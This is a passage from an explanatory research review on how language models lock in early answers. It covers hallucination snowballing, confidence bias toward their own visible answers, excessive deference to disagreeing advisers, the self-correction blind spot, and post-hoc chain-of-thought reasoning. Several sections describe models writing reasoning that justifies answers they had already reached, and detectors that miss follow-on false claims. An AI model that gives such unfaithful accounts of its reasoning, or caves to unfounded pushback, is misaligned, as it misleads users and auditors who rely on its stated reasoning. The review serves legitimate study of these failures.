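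In an invented example, a model is about to name a senator's college and gives Dartmouth 80% and Bowdoin 20%. If the reference gives the same probabilities, δ is zero for both colleges, and so are the bias and the variance. If the reference gives Dartmouth 20% and Bowdoin 80%, δ is 1.39 for Dartmouth and −1.39 for Bowdoin. The mean is then 0.83, its square is 0.69 and the variance is 1.23. The model's entropy is 0.50 in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from entropy alone.

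In Chakrabarti's account, sampling then turns the variance into a lasting error. Once "Dartmouth" is in the text, the model can predict the rest of a sentence about Dartmouth with high confidence.

He goes further and writes that the variance has no component that the model can read. This is algebraically wrong, because Var[δ] expands to Var[log p_M] + Var[log p_O] − 2Cov[log p_M, log p_O], and the first term needs only the model's own probabilities. A signal can also correlate with the variance without appearing in its formula. We therefore need measurements to find out whether the model's own uncertainty misses later false claims.

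His measurements partly support this. Entropy and variance both jump at the first false claim. Entropy loses half of its jump within one token, while the square root of the variance takes three to five tokens to do so. Both then settle only slightly above their starting levels. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the square root of the variance rose from 0.75 before the false claim to 0.82 afterwards, and entropy rose by about the same proportion, from 0.57 to 0.63.

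The variance makes up a growing share of the disagreement as models get larger, from 31% of the squared total at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. This is because the variance and the bias both shrink with size, but the bias shrinks faster.

### Why detectors may miss the later claims

*Semantic entropy* is a popular way to detect false claims without a reference. A program samples many of the model's answers to the same prompt, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. A high score means the answers vary widely in meaning, which is often a sign of guessing.

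Chakrabarti measured the semantic entropy of false claims in the four smaller Qwen3 models, using 25 sampled answers per prompt. It was 28% to 34% lower on a false claim that directly followed another than on the first one in a run. There were 10,900 of these follow-on claims and 2,858 first claims, so a monitor that looks for high semantic entropy would be worst at catching the most common kind of false claim.

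Some of this gap may come from the scoring method. For each claim, the program sorted the 25 answers into those that support it, those that contradict it and those that are neutral. Suppose a model invents a college for a senator and then adds that he captained the rowing team there. Most of the other answers will not mention rowing, so they count as neutral, and the entropy is close to zero. The entropy would then be low because the other answers don't address the claim, not because the model had become confident.

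The comparison also covers only false claims. A detector could still tell them from true claims if the true ones scored even lower. Chakrabarti acknowledges that he hasn't directly compared detectors on these follow-on claims.

### Reducing the variance

The intervention runs the reference model alongside the writing model. When the reference model gives a token a high probability that the writing model underestimates by much more than usual, a controller adjusts the writing model's probabilities for two tokens. The adjustment reduces the variance of δ but keeps its mean fixed, so it does not simply pull the writing model towards the reference on average. The writing model then continues, and the checker labels the remaining claims.

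The share of false claims in the rest of the response fell by between 35% and 74% across six models from three families. It fell from 45.7% to 11.9% in Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and from 60.6% to 39.4% in OLMo 3 (7 billion). The responses stayed the same length and made about as many claims, so the models didn't improve by saying less.

The samples were small, with 20 to 23 responses for each Qwen3 and OLMo model and about 85 for each Llama model. Chakrabarti also chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, which exaggerates the effect, and he describes the figures as a ceiling. However, settings that reduced the variance as soon as the trigger fired helped in all six models, while settings that increased it had no effect or made results worse in the Qwen3 and OLMo models. If any disturbance to the text were enough, both kinds of setting should have helped.

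A second version acted only in the gap between two consecutive false claims and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This result is much harder to interpret because Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim was false. The comparison rate of false second claims was therefore 100% by construction, and regenerating those claims by any method would make some of them true. In his data, the 8-billion-parameter model follows a false claim with another about half the time. With the intervention, 61% to 67% of its second claims were still false. The selected cases may have been harder than average, but without a version that regenerates the text and leaves the variance alone, we can't say what the intervention added.

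The method is also not yet practical, because it needs the stronger model at every step, and anyone who can run that model would normally let it write the answer.

### Are bigger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti's abstract begins, "Bigger language models are less reliable." His evidence is what he calls degradation, the relative rise in the rate of false claims from the start of a response to the end. The table shows the rate at the end for the Qwen3 models, calculated by multiplying the starting rate by one plus the degradation. It covers his three sets of prompts: LongFact++, biographies from FActScore, and WildHallucinations, which asks about things that came up in real chatbot conversations.

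| Model size (parameters) | LongFact++, start → end | FActScore, start → end | WildHallucinations, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% → 72% | 97% → 99% | 89% → 92% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% → 57% | 90% → 95% | 66% → 88% |
| 4 billion | 27% → 49% | 67% → 92% | 59% → 82% |
| 8 billion | 21% → 42% | 42% → 69% | 50% → 87% |
| 14 billion | 19% → 34% | 16% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| 32 billion | 11% → 28% | 14% → 45% | 45% → 85% |

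On LongFact++, which has the most prompts, each larger model makes false claims at a lower rate than the one before it, both at the start and at the end of a response. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate at the end is lower than the average over a whole response for each of the four smallest models. Its rate rises by 153% from start to end and the smallest model's by 14%, but the smallest model starts at 63%, so its rate can't rise by more than 59%.

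This limit also explains the 39-fold growth in degradation reported in the abstract. The figure appears to come from comparing 230% for the 32-billion model on FActScore with 5.8% for the 1.7-billion model, whose degradation could not have exceeded 11% because that model starts at 90% false. Log-odds don't have this ceiling, and on that scale the decline on LongFact++ shows no clear trend above 4 billion parameters, where the slopes are 1.00, 0.98, 0.81 and 1.14.

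The headline claim has some support among the largest models. On FActScore and WildHallucinations, the 32-billion-parameter model has a higher rate of false claims at the end of its responses than the 14-billion one, and a slightly higher rate over the whole response. The FActScore estimates are too uncertain to show which model is worse. The gap on WildHallucinations is larger, but it is based on 48 prompts with one answer each.

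The decline within a response appears in nearly all of Chakrabarti's fits. Self-conditioning is one explanation. Another is that writers, and the models that learned from them, tend to put the best-known facts first, so later claims would be harder whatever came before them. His analysis accounts for some topics being harder than others, but not for the order of facts within an answer.

He is the paper's only author, and a Claude model did all the fact-checking. No human has checked a sample so far. The models were all open, had at most 32 billion parameters and wrote without a reasoning phase. The test by Sinha and colleagues suggests that size alone does not remove the influence of past errors, even in models several times larger, but that test used sums. Nobody seems to have measured p and q for factual claims in the largest current models.

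## What happens when a model can see its own earlier answer

A model that can see its own earlier answer becomes more confident in it and changes it less often. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, call this a *choice-supportive bias*, psychologists' term for the tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. But they also found that the same models gave far too much weight to anyone who disagreed with them.

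### An answer shown and an answer hidden

The main tests used Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), an open-weight model from Google. In the first turn, Gemma answered a two-option question, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers chose the incorrect option for each question so that Gemma would be right about 75% of the time. They also recorded the probability Gemma gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match how often Gemma was right.

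In the second turn, the researchers repeated the question and asked for a final answer. In half of the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead. The prompt also included advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The researchers invented this adviser, so they could give it any answer and any accuracy. Combining the two ways of showing the first answer, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels gave 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

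Researchers can hide a language model's earlier answer completely by deleting it from the context. They couldn't do this with people, who would remember what they had said.

Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. The table breaks this down by the kind of advice. The last two columns compare Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give. The 12% in the first row is derived from the averages and is not a published figure.

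| Advice | Changed, answer hidden | Changed, answer shown | Excess confidence, hidden | Excess confidence, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0 points | +21 points |
| Adviser agrees | near 0% | 0% | +5 points | +9 points |
| Adviser disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |

Without a dissenting adviser, Gemma never changed an answer it could see, although the prompt told it that it could.

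Part of the gap in the first row comes from random sampling. When the answer is hidden, Gemma answers the question again, and at a temperature of 1 the second answer sometimes differs from the first. The confidence figures are better evidence because they don't depend on which option a single draw picked. When Gemma received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right with the answer hidden and 21 points too high with the answer shown, though seeing the answer gave it no new information.

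This is the double counting from the administrator example. If Gemma had started at 75%, or odds of 3:1, a rise of 21 points would take it to 96%, or 24:1. Gemma would then have counted its own answer as an independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 8:1, when the correct ratio is 1:1.

### Simpler causes

To check whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer without reading the question, the researchers gave it a task it always got right, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced its visible answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, so it was reading the question. But this only rules out blind copying when the right answer is obvious. A model that is unsure about a latitude has more reason to rely on the visible answer. Even on this easy task, Gemma kept the wrong number about a quarter of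 the time.

Models might also favour anything written in the context over facts they have to recall from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the earlier answer were both in the context. Gemma changed its answer 17.2% of the time when that answer was shown and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden. The bias was about as large as with real cities.

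The effect depended on who had given the answer. When told that the answer came from a different language model of similar size, Gemma changed its mind 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown, which is not a significant difference. Gemma seems to have ignored the other model's answer, although it gained confidence from seeing its own. By Bayes' rule it should have done the reverse, because only the other model's answer could be new evidence.

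### Too much weight on disagreement

When Gemma could not see its first answer and an adviser disagreed with that answer, the model switched 85% of the time, and its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. When the adviser agreed, its confidence moved only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

On a question with two options, a Bayesian switches answers only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the Bayesian's confidence in its first answer. The researchers measured Gemma's actual switching point, again with its earlier answer hidden.

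| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayes' rule says switch below | Gemma switched more than half the time below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Even when the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 50%, which is no better than chance on a two-way question, Gemma usually gave way to the adviser unless its own confidence was above 77%. Around switching points like this one, its behaviour changed abruptly, from almost always giving way to almost never.

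Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have taught models to defer, but they did not compare models with and without this training. Plain flattery doesn't fit the results very well, because a model that tries to please the speaker should also give too much weight to agreement.

The results fit those of Kawada and Kellis, who found that models give too little weight to a view they have not written down. Once the view is in the context, the model's confidence in it gets a boost. This boost and the model's overreaction to disagreement have opposite effects on its confidence. In the bottom row of the first table, with the answer visible and the adviser disagreeing, Gemma's confidence was only 9 points too high. Someone who tested only that condition would have concluded that Gemma weighs evidence fairly well, but after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing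 the answer, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have.

Hiding an agent's earlier verdict during review removes the boost. But if a critic then objects, the agent is in the condition where Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time, so the review could lead a triage agent to abandon a correct decision.

Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview were also more likely to keep an earlier answer when they could see it. GPT-4o overreacted to disagreement as well, but the researchers couldn't check o1-preview for this because they had no access to its probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. All these models date from early 2025 or before. At least in Gemma, the pattern extends beyond questions about latitudes, since a formula fitted to its answers on trivia questions also predicted its answers and confidence on maths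 problems.

### The same mistake under two labels

In a chat, the model's input includes markers that show which parts the user wrote and which parts the model wrote. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses these markers to test whether a model that doesn't correct a mistake lacks the knowledge to do so. It puts the same mistake either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, to which the model writes a new reply. In one example, where the mistake was that 1 + 1 is 3, the model explained that the answer is 2 when the mistake was in the user's message, but ended the reply without correcting it when the mistake was in its own.

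Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and calculates it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the model corrects mistakes equally often in a user's message and in its own reply, and a blind spot of 1 means it never corrects its own mistakes. A model that corrects 55.6% of mistakes in a user's message and 36.3% in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 0.35.

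The benchmark has three sets of mistakes: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 school maths problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models actually made. Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Most companies don't let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply, so Tsui could test few closed models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's blind spot was 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. On tasks outside maths, such as keeping track of objects, the average blind spot was 62.8%.

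Because the blind spot is a ratio, a model can have a small blind spot and still correct few errors. Tsui trained one small Llama model until its blind spot on the hardest problems was 21%, but the model fixed only 23% of the errors in its own replies and 30% of those in a user's message.

The planted mistakes also differ from the ones models naturally make. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. He says the 64.5% comes from his controlled design and is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice. Models may miss the other 90% or so because they lack the knowledge to recognize the errors, or because the user's message did not prompt them to use it.

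These low percentages agree with older work on self-correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes models correct their own mistakes on general tasks. Models did correct their mistakes when they had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after large-scale training in self-correction. In Tsui's tests, models often left planted errors uncorrected even though they were able to correct them, whereas models often can't recognise the real errors they make.

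### What "Wait" does

Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the planted mistake and let the model continue. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Some of this effect may be mechanical. After "The answer is 3." the most likely next token is often the one that ends the reply, which leaves no room for a correction. Adding "Wait" forces the reply to continue, and in written text the word often comes just before someone changes their mind. Because every question in the benchmark starts from a mistake, the benchmark can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. Given Kumaran and colleagues' result on disagreement, that seems worth checking before adding the word to an agent's prompt.

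Tsui attributes the blind spot to the data used to train models as assistants. He counted words that often signal a correction, including "Wait", "No" and "Hold on", in several public datasets. In five datasets of ordinary assistant replies, the typical example contained none. In two datasets of worked reasoning, the typical examples contained 30 and 170. The gap is very large, though the reasoning texts are also much longer, which by itself raises the count, and words like "But" don't always introduce a correction.

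A training experiment gives stronger support. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) for two passes over 5,306 examples of worked reasoning, and its average blind spot fell by 76%. On the school maths problems, the blind spot fell from 97% to 35%. More than 98% of the examples were not about maths, so the model probably learned a habit of rechecking its work rather than new maths. Reasoning models, which get far more of this training, had little or no blind spot.

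He also looked inside two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. At the last token of the mistake, he averaged the difference in the model's internal activations between the two versions, which gives a direction in the space of activations:

d = mean of (activations when the mistake is its own − activations when it is the user's)

Subtracting this direction from one layer while the model read its own mistake made the model correct itself more often, while subtracting a random direction of the same size mostly did not. When the subtraction was very strong, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that begins an assistant's reply before correcting the mistake, as if a user had written the earlier text. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

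The design can't separate the effect of who wrote the mistake from the effect of where it appears, because a mistake in the user's message comes before a new reply, while a mistake in the model's own reply comes in the middle of one. Tsui acknowledges this and limits his claim to the role label.

### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to have proved when the blind spot occurs. They start from the vector of numbers h_t that a model computes at step t. The matrix J_t describes how a small change at one step changes the next, and multiplying these matrices gives the effect of an early error after T steps:

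F_T = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T, where J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_{t−1}

The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of F_T. If it is below 1, applying F_T again and again makes a small error shrink. According to their main theorem, the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is 1 or more. Another theorem concerns words like "Wait". If κ measures how strongly such a word changes the model's internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1, the word triggers a correction exactly when

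κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The two theorems do not fit together. When ρ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so a word with any positive effect would pass the test in the cases where the blind spot is supposed to exist. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous there. To explain Tsui's result they use ρ = 0.95, but their own theorem implies there is no blind spot at that value. Their proof of the threshold also concludes that κ is *below* it, while the theorem states that κ is above it.

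The theory also doesn't explain why it matters whether a mistake is the model's own. A mistake in the model's reply and one in the user's message both reach the model as text in its context. Petrova and Vejsiu say only that errors from outside follow a different path, which is what they set out to explain.

Their measurements don't make the theory more convincing. They report ρ above 1 for conventionally trained models with large blind spots and below 1 for two models trained with reinforcement learning, but Tsui's explanation predicts the same division. Their results table lists an average blind spot of 64.5% across four models, which is Tsui's figure for 14 models, while the separate figures for the four average about 36%. Until someone repeats the measurements, their theory adds little to Tsui's explanation.

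### Tasks revealed in stages

Users rarely say everything they want in their first message. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models perform when the details come later. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. In the *full* condition, the model gets the whole instruction at once. In the *sharded* condition, another language model plays a user who reveals at most one piece of it per turn. In one problem, for example, the simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

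The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 conversations. Averaged over tasks, scores in the sharded condition were 39% lower, in relative terms, than in the full one. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models that got all the pieces at once in a list scored 95% as well as with the original wording, so splitting the instructions hadn't damaged them. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

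Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Best performance, measured as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, fell by 16%. Unreliability, measured as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, rose by 112%. A model could often still solve the same problem on a lucky run, which would make sense if its success depended on what it guessed in the first few turns.

They then looked at when a model first offered a complete answer. Conversations where this happened in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, and those where it happened in the last fifth scored 64.4. This covers only the code and maths tasks, because in the other four the models nearly always answered straight away. Every model scored higher when its first answer came in the last fifth rather than the first, though for four of the 15 the score fell at some point from one fifth to the next.

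Problems on which models answer early may differ from the others, so the link between early answers and lower scores does not show that answering early causes them. The simulation also ends a conversation as soon as an answer is right. If the researchers divided the turns that took place into fifths, any correct first attempt would automatically fall into the last fifth and raise the score for that fifth. But models that answer early also get more attempts, and any correct one counts, which should have raised their scores.

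In another test, the simulated user ended a sharded conversation by listing every piece of the instruction again in one final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same list with no earlier conversation. The final message contained everything GPT-4o needed, so the earlier conversation must account for the 14-point gap. That conversation included the user's messages as well as GPT-4o's answers, and this test does not separate their effects.

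### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, isolate the effect of a model's earlier replies by changing only the model's side of the conversation. They ran a sharded test, in which the instruction comes in pieces over several messages, on five models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five lost points when the instruction was split up, from 13.7 points out of 100 for Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then replaced every reply but the last in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were, and had the model write its final reply again.

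Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with short replacements and 0.068 with replacements padded to the length of the originals, so a shorter context was not the reason for the gain.

The average is small, but some effects were large, in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that call software functions and fell by 0.133 on writing code, where an earlier draft is presumably useful. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. The table shows results for the four tasks graded pass or fail.

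| Original result | Conversations | Result after replacing the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 595 | 303 passed (50.9%) |
| Passed | 1,329 | 195 failed (14.7%) |

Removing all of the model's earlier replies changed the result in 498 of these 1,924 conversations, about a quarter, but the net gain was only 108. Those replies can therefore strongly affect individual conversations, even though removing them helps very little on average.

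In another experiment, Turn Surgery, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and had the model regenerate all the later ones. In 151 of 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one of these replacements improved the final score. This effect seems much larger than 0.027, mostly because of three features of the measurement.

The researchers chose only conversations that had gone badly. For the pass/fail tasks, they took cases that the model passed with the full instruction and failed with the sharded one. Because these conversations had already failed, an edit could only help or do nothing, whereas some edits in the first experiment turned a pass into a fail. In the pass/fail tasks, 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%) went from fail to pass with some single edit. About a third of all conversations went badly enough to qualify, so even if the 63.7% figure held for all of them, it would amount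 to only about 21% of all conversations.

The figure also counts a conversation as improved if any of its edits worked, and each conversation had about six. If, hypothetically, each edit had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one of six would succeed is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. When each position is counted separately and conversations are weighted equally, 31.5% of edits helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% hurt.

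Luck played some part, because the models don't always give the same output even at a temperature of 0. A conversation chosen for its bad result will often do better when rerun without an edit, but the researchers compared each edited run with the original run instead of a fresh one. When they repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more, 43 (71.7%) had the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs. Many of the effects are therefore real, but the researchers would need to rerun the unedited conversations to find out how many.

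Removing a harmful reply requires knowing which one it is. Turn Surgery finds it by removing each reply in turn and checking the result against the known answer. A reply's position was a poor guide, because harmful replies were scattered through the conversations. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) instead estimates which early misreading ruled out what the user wanted, so that an assistant can drop or check that one and keep the rest.

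### Which explanation fits

One explanation is that models learn coherence from the text they train on, as Zhang and colleagues suggested for invented factors. In written conversations, people tend to defend what they said themselves and dispute what others said, so a model that has learned to continue such conversations would stick to its own answers and treat other people's more critically. This fits the finding that Gemma's bias disappeared when the answer came from another model. A simpler version, in which models stick to any answer in the context, does not. Neither version explains why Gemma gave way to an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss.

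The explanation with the best experimental support is that training data contains few examples of people correcting their own mistakes, since adding such examples changed the behaviour. The shortage explains why a model doesn't stop mid-reply to correct itself, but it doesn't fully explain Kumaran and colleagues' result. They asked Gemma for a final answer in a new turn, so it didn't have to interrupt itself, and its confidence was still 21 points too high.

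Role labels seem to be part of how a model distinguishes its own text from text written by others, and changing how the model represents those labels changes how often it corrects itself. This explains how the bias works more than why models have it. A label may not even be necessary, because telling Gemma in words that another model had given the answer removed the effect.

Finally, models may be right to trust their earlier answers. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it, much as a doctor may rely on a diagnosis in her notes without repeating the tests. This is sensible when the evidence is no longer in the context.

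In these experiments, Gemma had no good reason to trust its earlier answer, which it gave in one step without any reasoning. With the invented cities, the evidence was still in the prompt, yet the bias was no smaller. Trusting its own answers may be a good habit in other settings that Gemma wrongly applied here.

Researchers could test whether a model responds to the quality of its earlier work by varying how much reasoning went into its first answer and whether the evidence is still visible. If seeing that answer raises the model's confidence by the same amount in every case, the model is not responding to quality. When reading an agent's log, such a model would trust a first guess as much as a conclusion drawn from many searches.

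## Whether reasoning before answering prevents early commitment

In 2023, models usually wrote out their steps before answering only when a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" told them to. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 do this by default, because their developers trained them with *reinforcement learning*. In this training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and each update makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. The text before the answer, called a *chain of thought*, can run to thousands of words.

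Although the answer no longer comes first, the model still writes its reasoning one token at a time and rereads it, so an early idea could commit it to an answer, as the opening "No" did with GPT-4. The training does little to discourage this, because a model that guesses correctly and then justifies the guess at length earns the same reward as one that works the answer out.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) puts this worry into a simple formal model called "hypothesis lock-in". The language model draws a first hypothesis h₀ from those the question q suggests, then produces each piece of reasoning R_t given that hypothesis and everything written so far:

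h₀ ~ P(· | q), then R_t ~ P(· | q, h₀, R₁, …, R_{t−1})

The formal model assumes that text contradicting the first hypothesis, h₀, is always improbable. Under that assumption, longer reasoning only elaborates h₀. Experiments are needed to test how far the assumption holds.

### Cutting the reasoning short

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a version of the oldest test, which interrupts the model partway through its reasoning, asks for an answer at once and checks whether it matches the answer given after the full reasoning. Matching answers after an early cut suggest that the rest of the reasoning was *post-hoc*, or written to support an answer the model had already settled on. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the amount of post-hoc reasoning varied widely, and larger models tended to depend less on their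 written reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran this test on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. They also showed the partial reasoning to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

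On MMLU, models interrupted near the start of their reasoning already tended to give their final answer, well before Gemini could tell from the text what it would be. On GPQA, the interrupted answers and Gemini's predictions both matched the final answer at around the chance rate at first, then improved together, at almost the same speed in DeepSeek-R1 and less closely in GPT-OSS. The same model can therefore write out reasoning for an answer it already has on some questions and use reasoning to reach the answer on others.

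Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning after every sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) on maths, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. For each cut they recorded p_i, the model's confidence in its favoured answer after i sentences. They call the sentence with the largest jump the *commitment boundary*:

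i* = the value of i that maximises p_i − p_{i−1}

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the size of the next one, so most of the increase came in a single sentence. Gemma often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b often did so after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models were often highly confident in a different answer and then dropped it, which should be rare under the lock-in model.

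Scalena and colleagues then changed numbers in the text. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary changed gpt-oss-20b's answer in 39% of runs, while altering 20% of those after it changed the answer in 5%. They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence on the answer. But when they altered the later numbers, they left the derivation up to the boundary intact, so the model could still read the answer off it. Altering half of the later numbers also changed the answer in 28% of runs, which suggests that the later steps do have some influence.

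### Reading the answer from internal activations

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple probe on yes/no questions, based on activations at the last token before the reasoning starts. Like the direction Tsui computed, the probe is a difference between average activations, here the average for questions the model goes on to answer "yes" minus the average for those it answers "no". The more closely a new question's activations align with this direction, the more the probe favours "yes". If it predicts the model's answers well, the activations carried information about the answer before the model began reasoning.

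Boppana and colleagues needed a probe that combines activations from all the text so far, because probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance. On an MMLU question about the term "New World Order", their probe assigned over 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could read the answer earlier in the largest model than in the smallest, presumably because the larger one could recall more of the answers.

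Probe results can be misleading, though. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, and probed the model just before its reasoning first named a wrong candidate. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. It had detected the model's next word, which a researcher could easily mistake for a decision about the answer.

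The same check supported the kind of probe that Boppana and colleagues used. When Han and colleagues probed all the text so far in Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, the final answer to MMLU questions was much easier to decode than the next candidate. They can't say what reversed the result, because the model, task and probe all changed together. The interruption test doesn't share the probes' weakness, and on MMLU its results were similar to theirs.

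Agents often have to decide on an action, such as whether to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict this decision from a reasoning model's activations, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction they had found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model's reasoning then often justified the reversed decision. This resembles the snowballed factorisation, except that the model doesn't write down its early commitment.

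*Why2Speak* (2026) found late commitment in a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. A probe of the model's internal state was used to predict the choice, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and 0.976 at the end. The early scores were little better than the 0.63 of a predictor given only the text. This comparison is needed because a choice can be predictable from the question before the model has made it.

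### Early answers that are right

Deciding early is correct behaviour on an easy question. Someone asked for the capital of France shouldn't become confident gradually.

Boppana and colleagues' results allow a rough check of how much accuracy a model loses by answering early. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer. On MMLU, this kept 97% of the model's original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and used half as many tokens. When the probe was confident, its answer was usually about as good as the one the model would have reached by continuing.

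The study by Scalena and colleagues provides even less evidence about wrong commitments, because it included only traces in which the reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. Nearly every trace in the sample must therefore end in the right answer. The result shows that models keep writing after they have reached an answer, but it can't show that they stick with wrong answers.

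All of these benchmarks also give the model the whole question at the start. Further reasoning can reveal a mistake, but no new facts arrive. A model could therefore settle on an answer early in every benchmark question and still revise its hypothesis properly when a new log entry contradicts it. It could also avoid settling early on the benchmarks but fail to revise when the log entry arrives.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tried to show that settling on an answer early is a bad sign. They cut reasoning traces from two 32-billion-parameter models at eleven evenly spaced points and measured how often the interrupted answers matched the final one. If agreement did not rise steadily, they labelled the trace "prematurely confident". Another model, o3-mini, then listed the logical flaws in each trace.

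| Benchmark | Flaws per trace, "prematurely confident" | Flaws per trace, gradual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The difference is large on common-sense questions, where a model least needs to reason, and almost disappears on two of the harder benchmarks. The pattern also held among correct answers. On CSQA, with a slightly different cut-off, the reasoning was flawed in 12.5% of the correct answers the model settled on early and 3.7% of those it reached gradually. This suggests that the written reasoning is unreliable as an explanation, which matters to anyone who audits it, even though the answers were right.

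The flaw counts depend on o3-mini's judgment, and one printed example looks like a false positive. The question is which idea James might *not* like. The model wrote that he would probably favour the "control model" and answered "manual". The audit treats this as a contradiction, but it seems reasonable to rule out the option he likes.

### When an agent's action changes but its account of the facts doesn't

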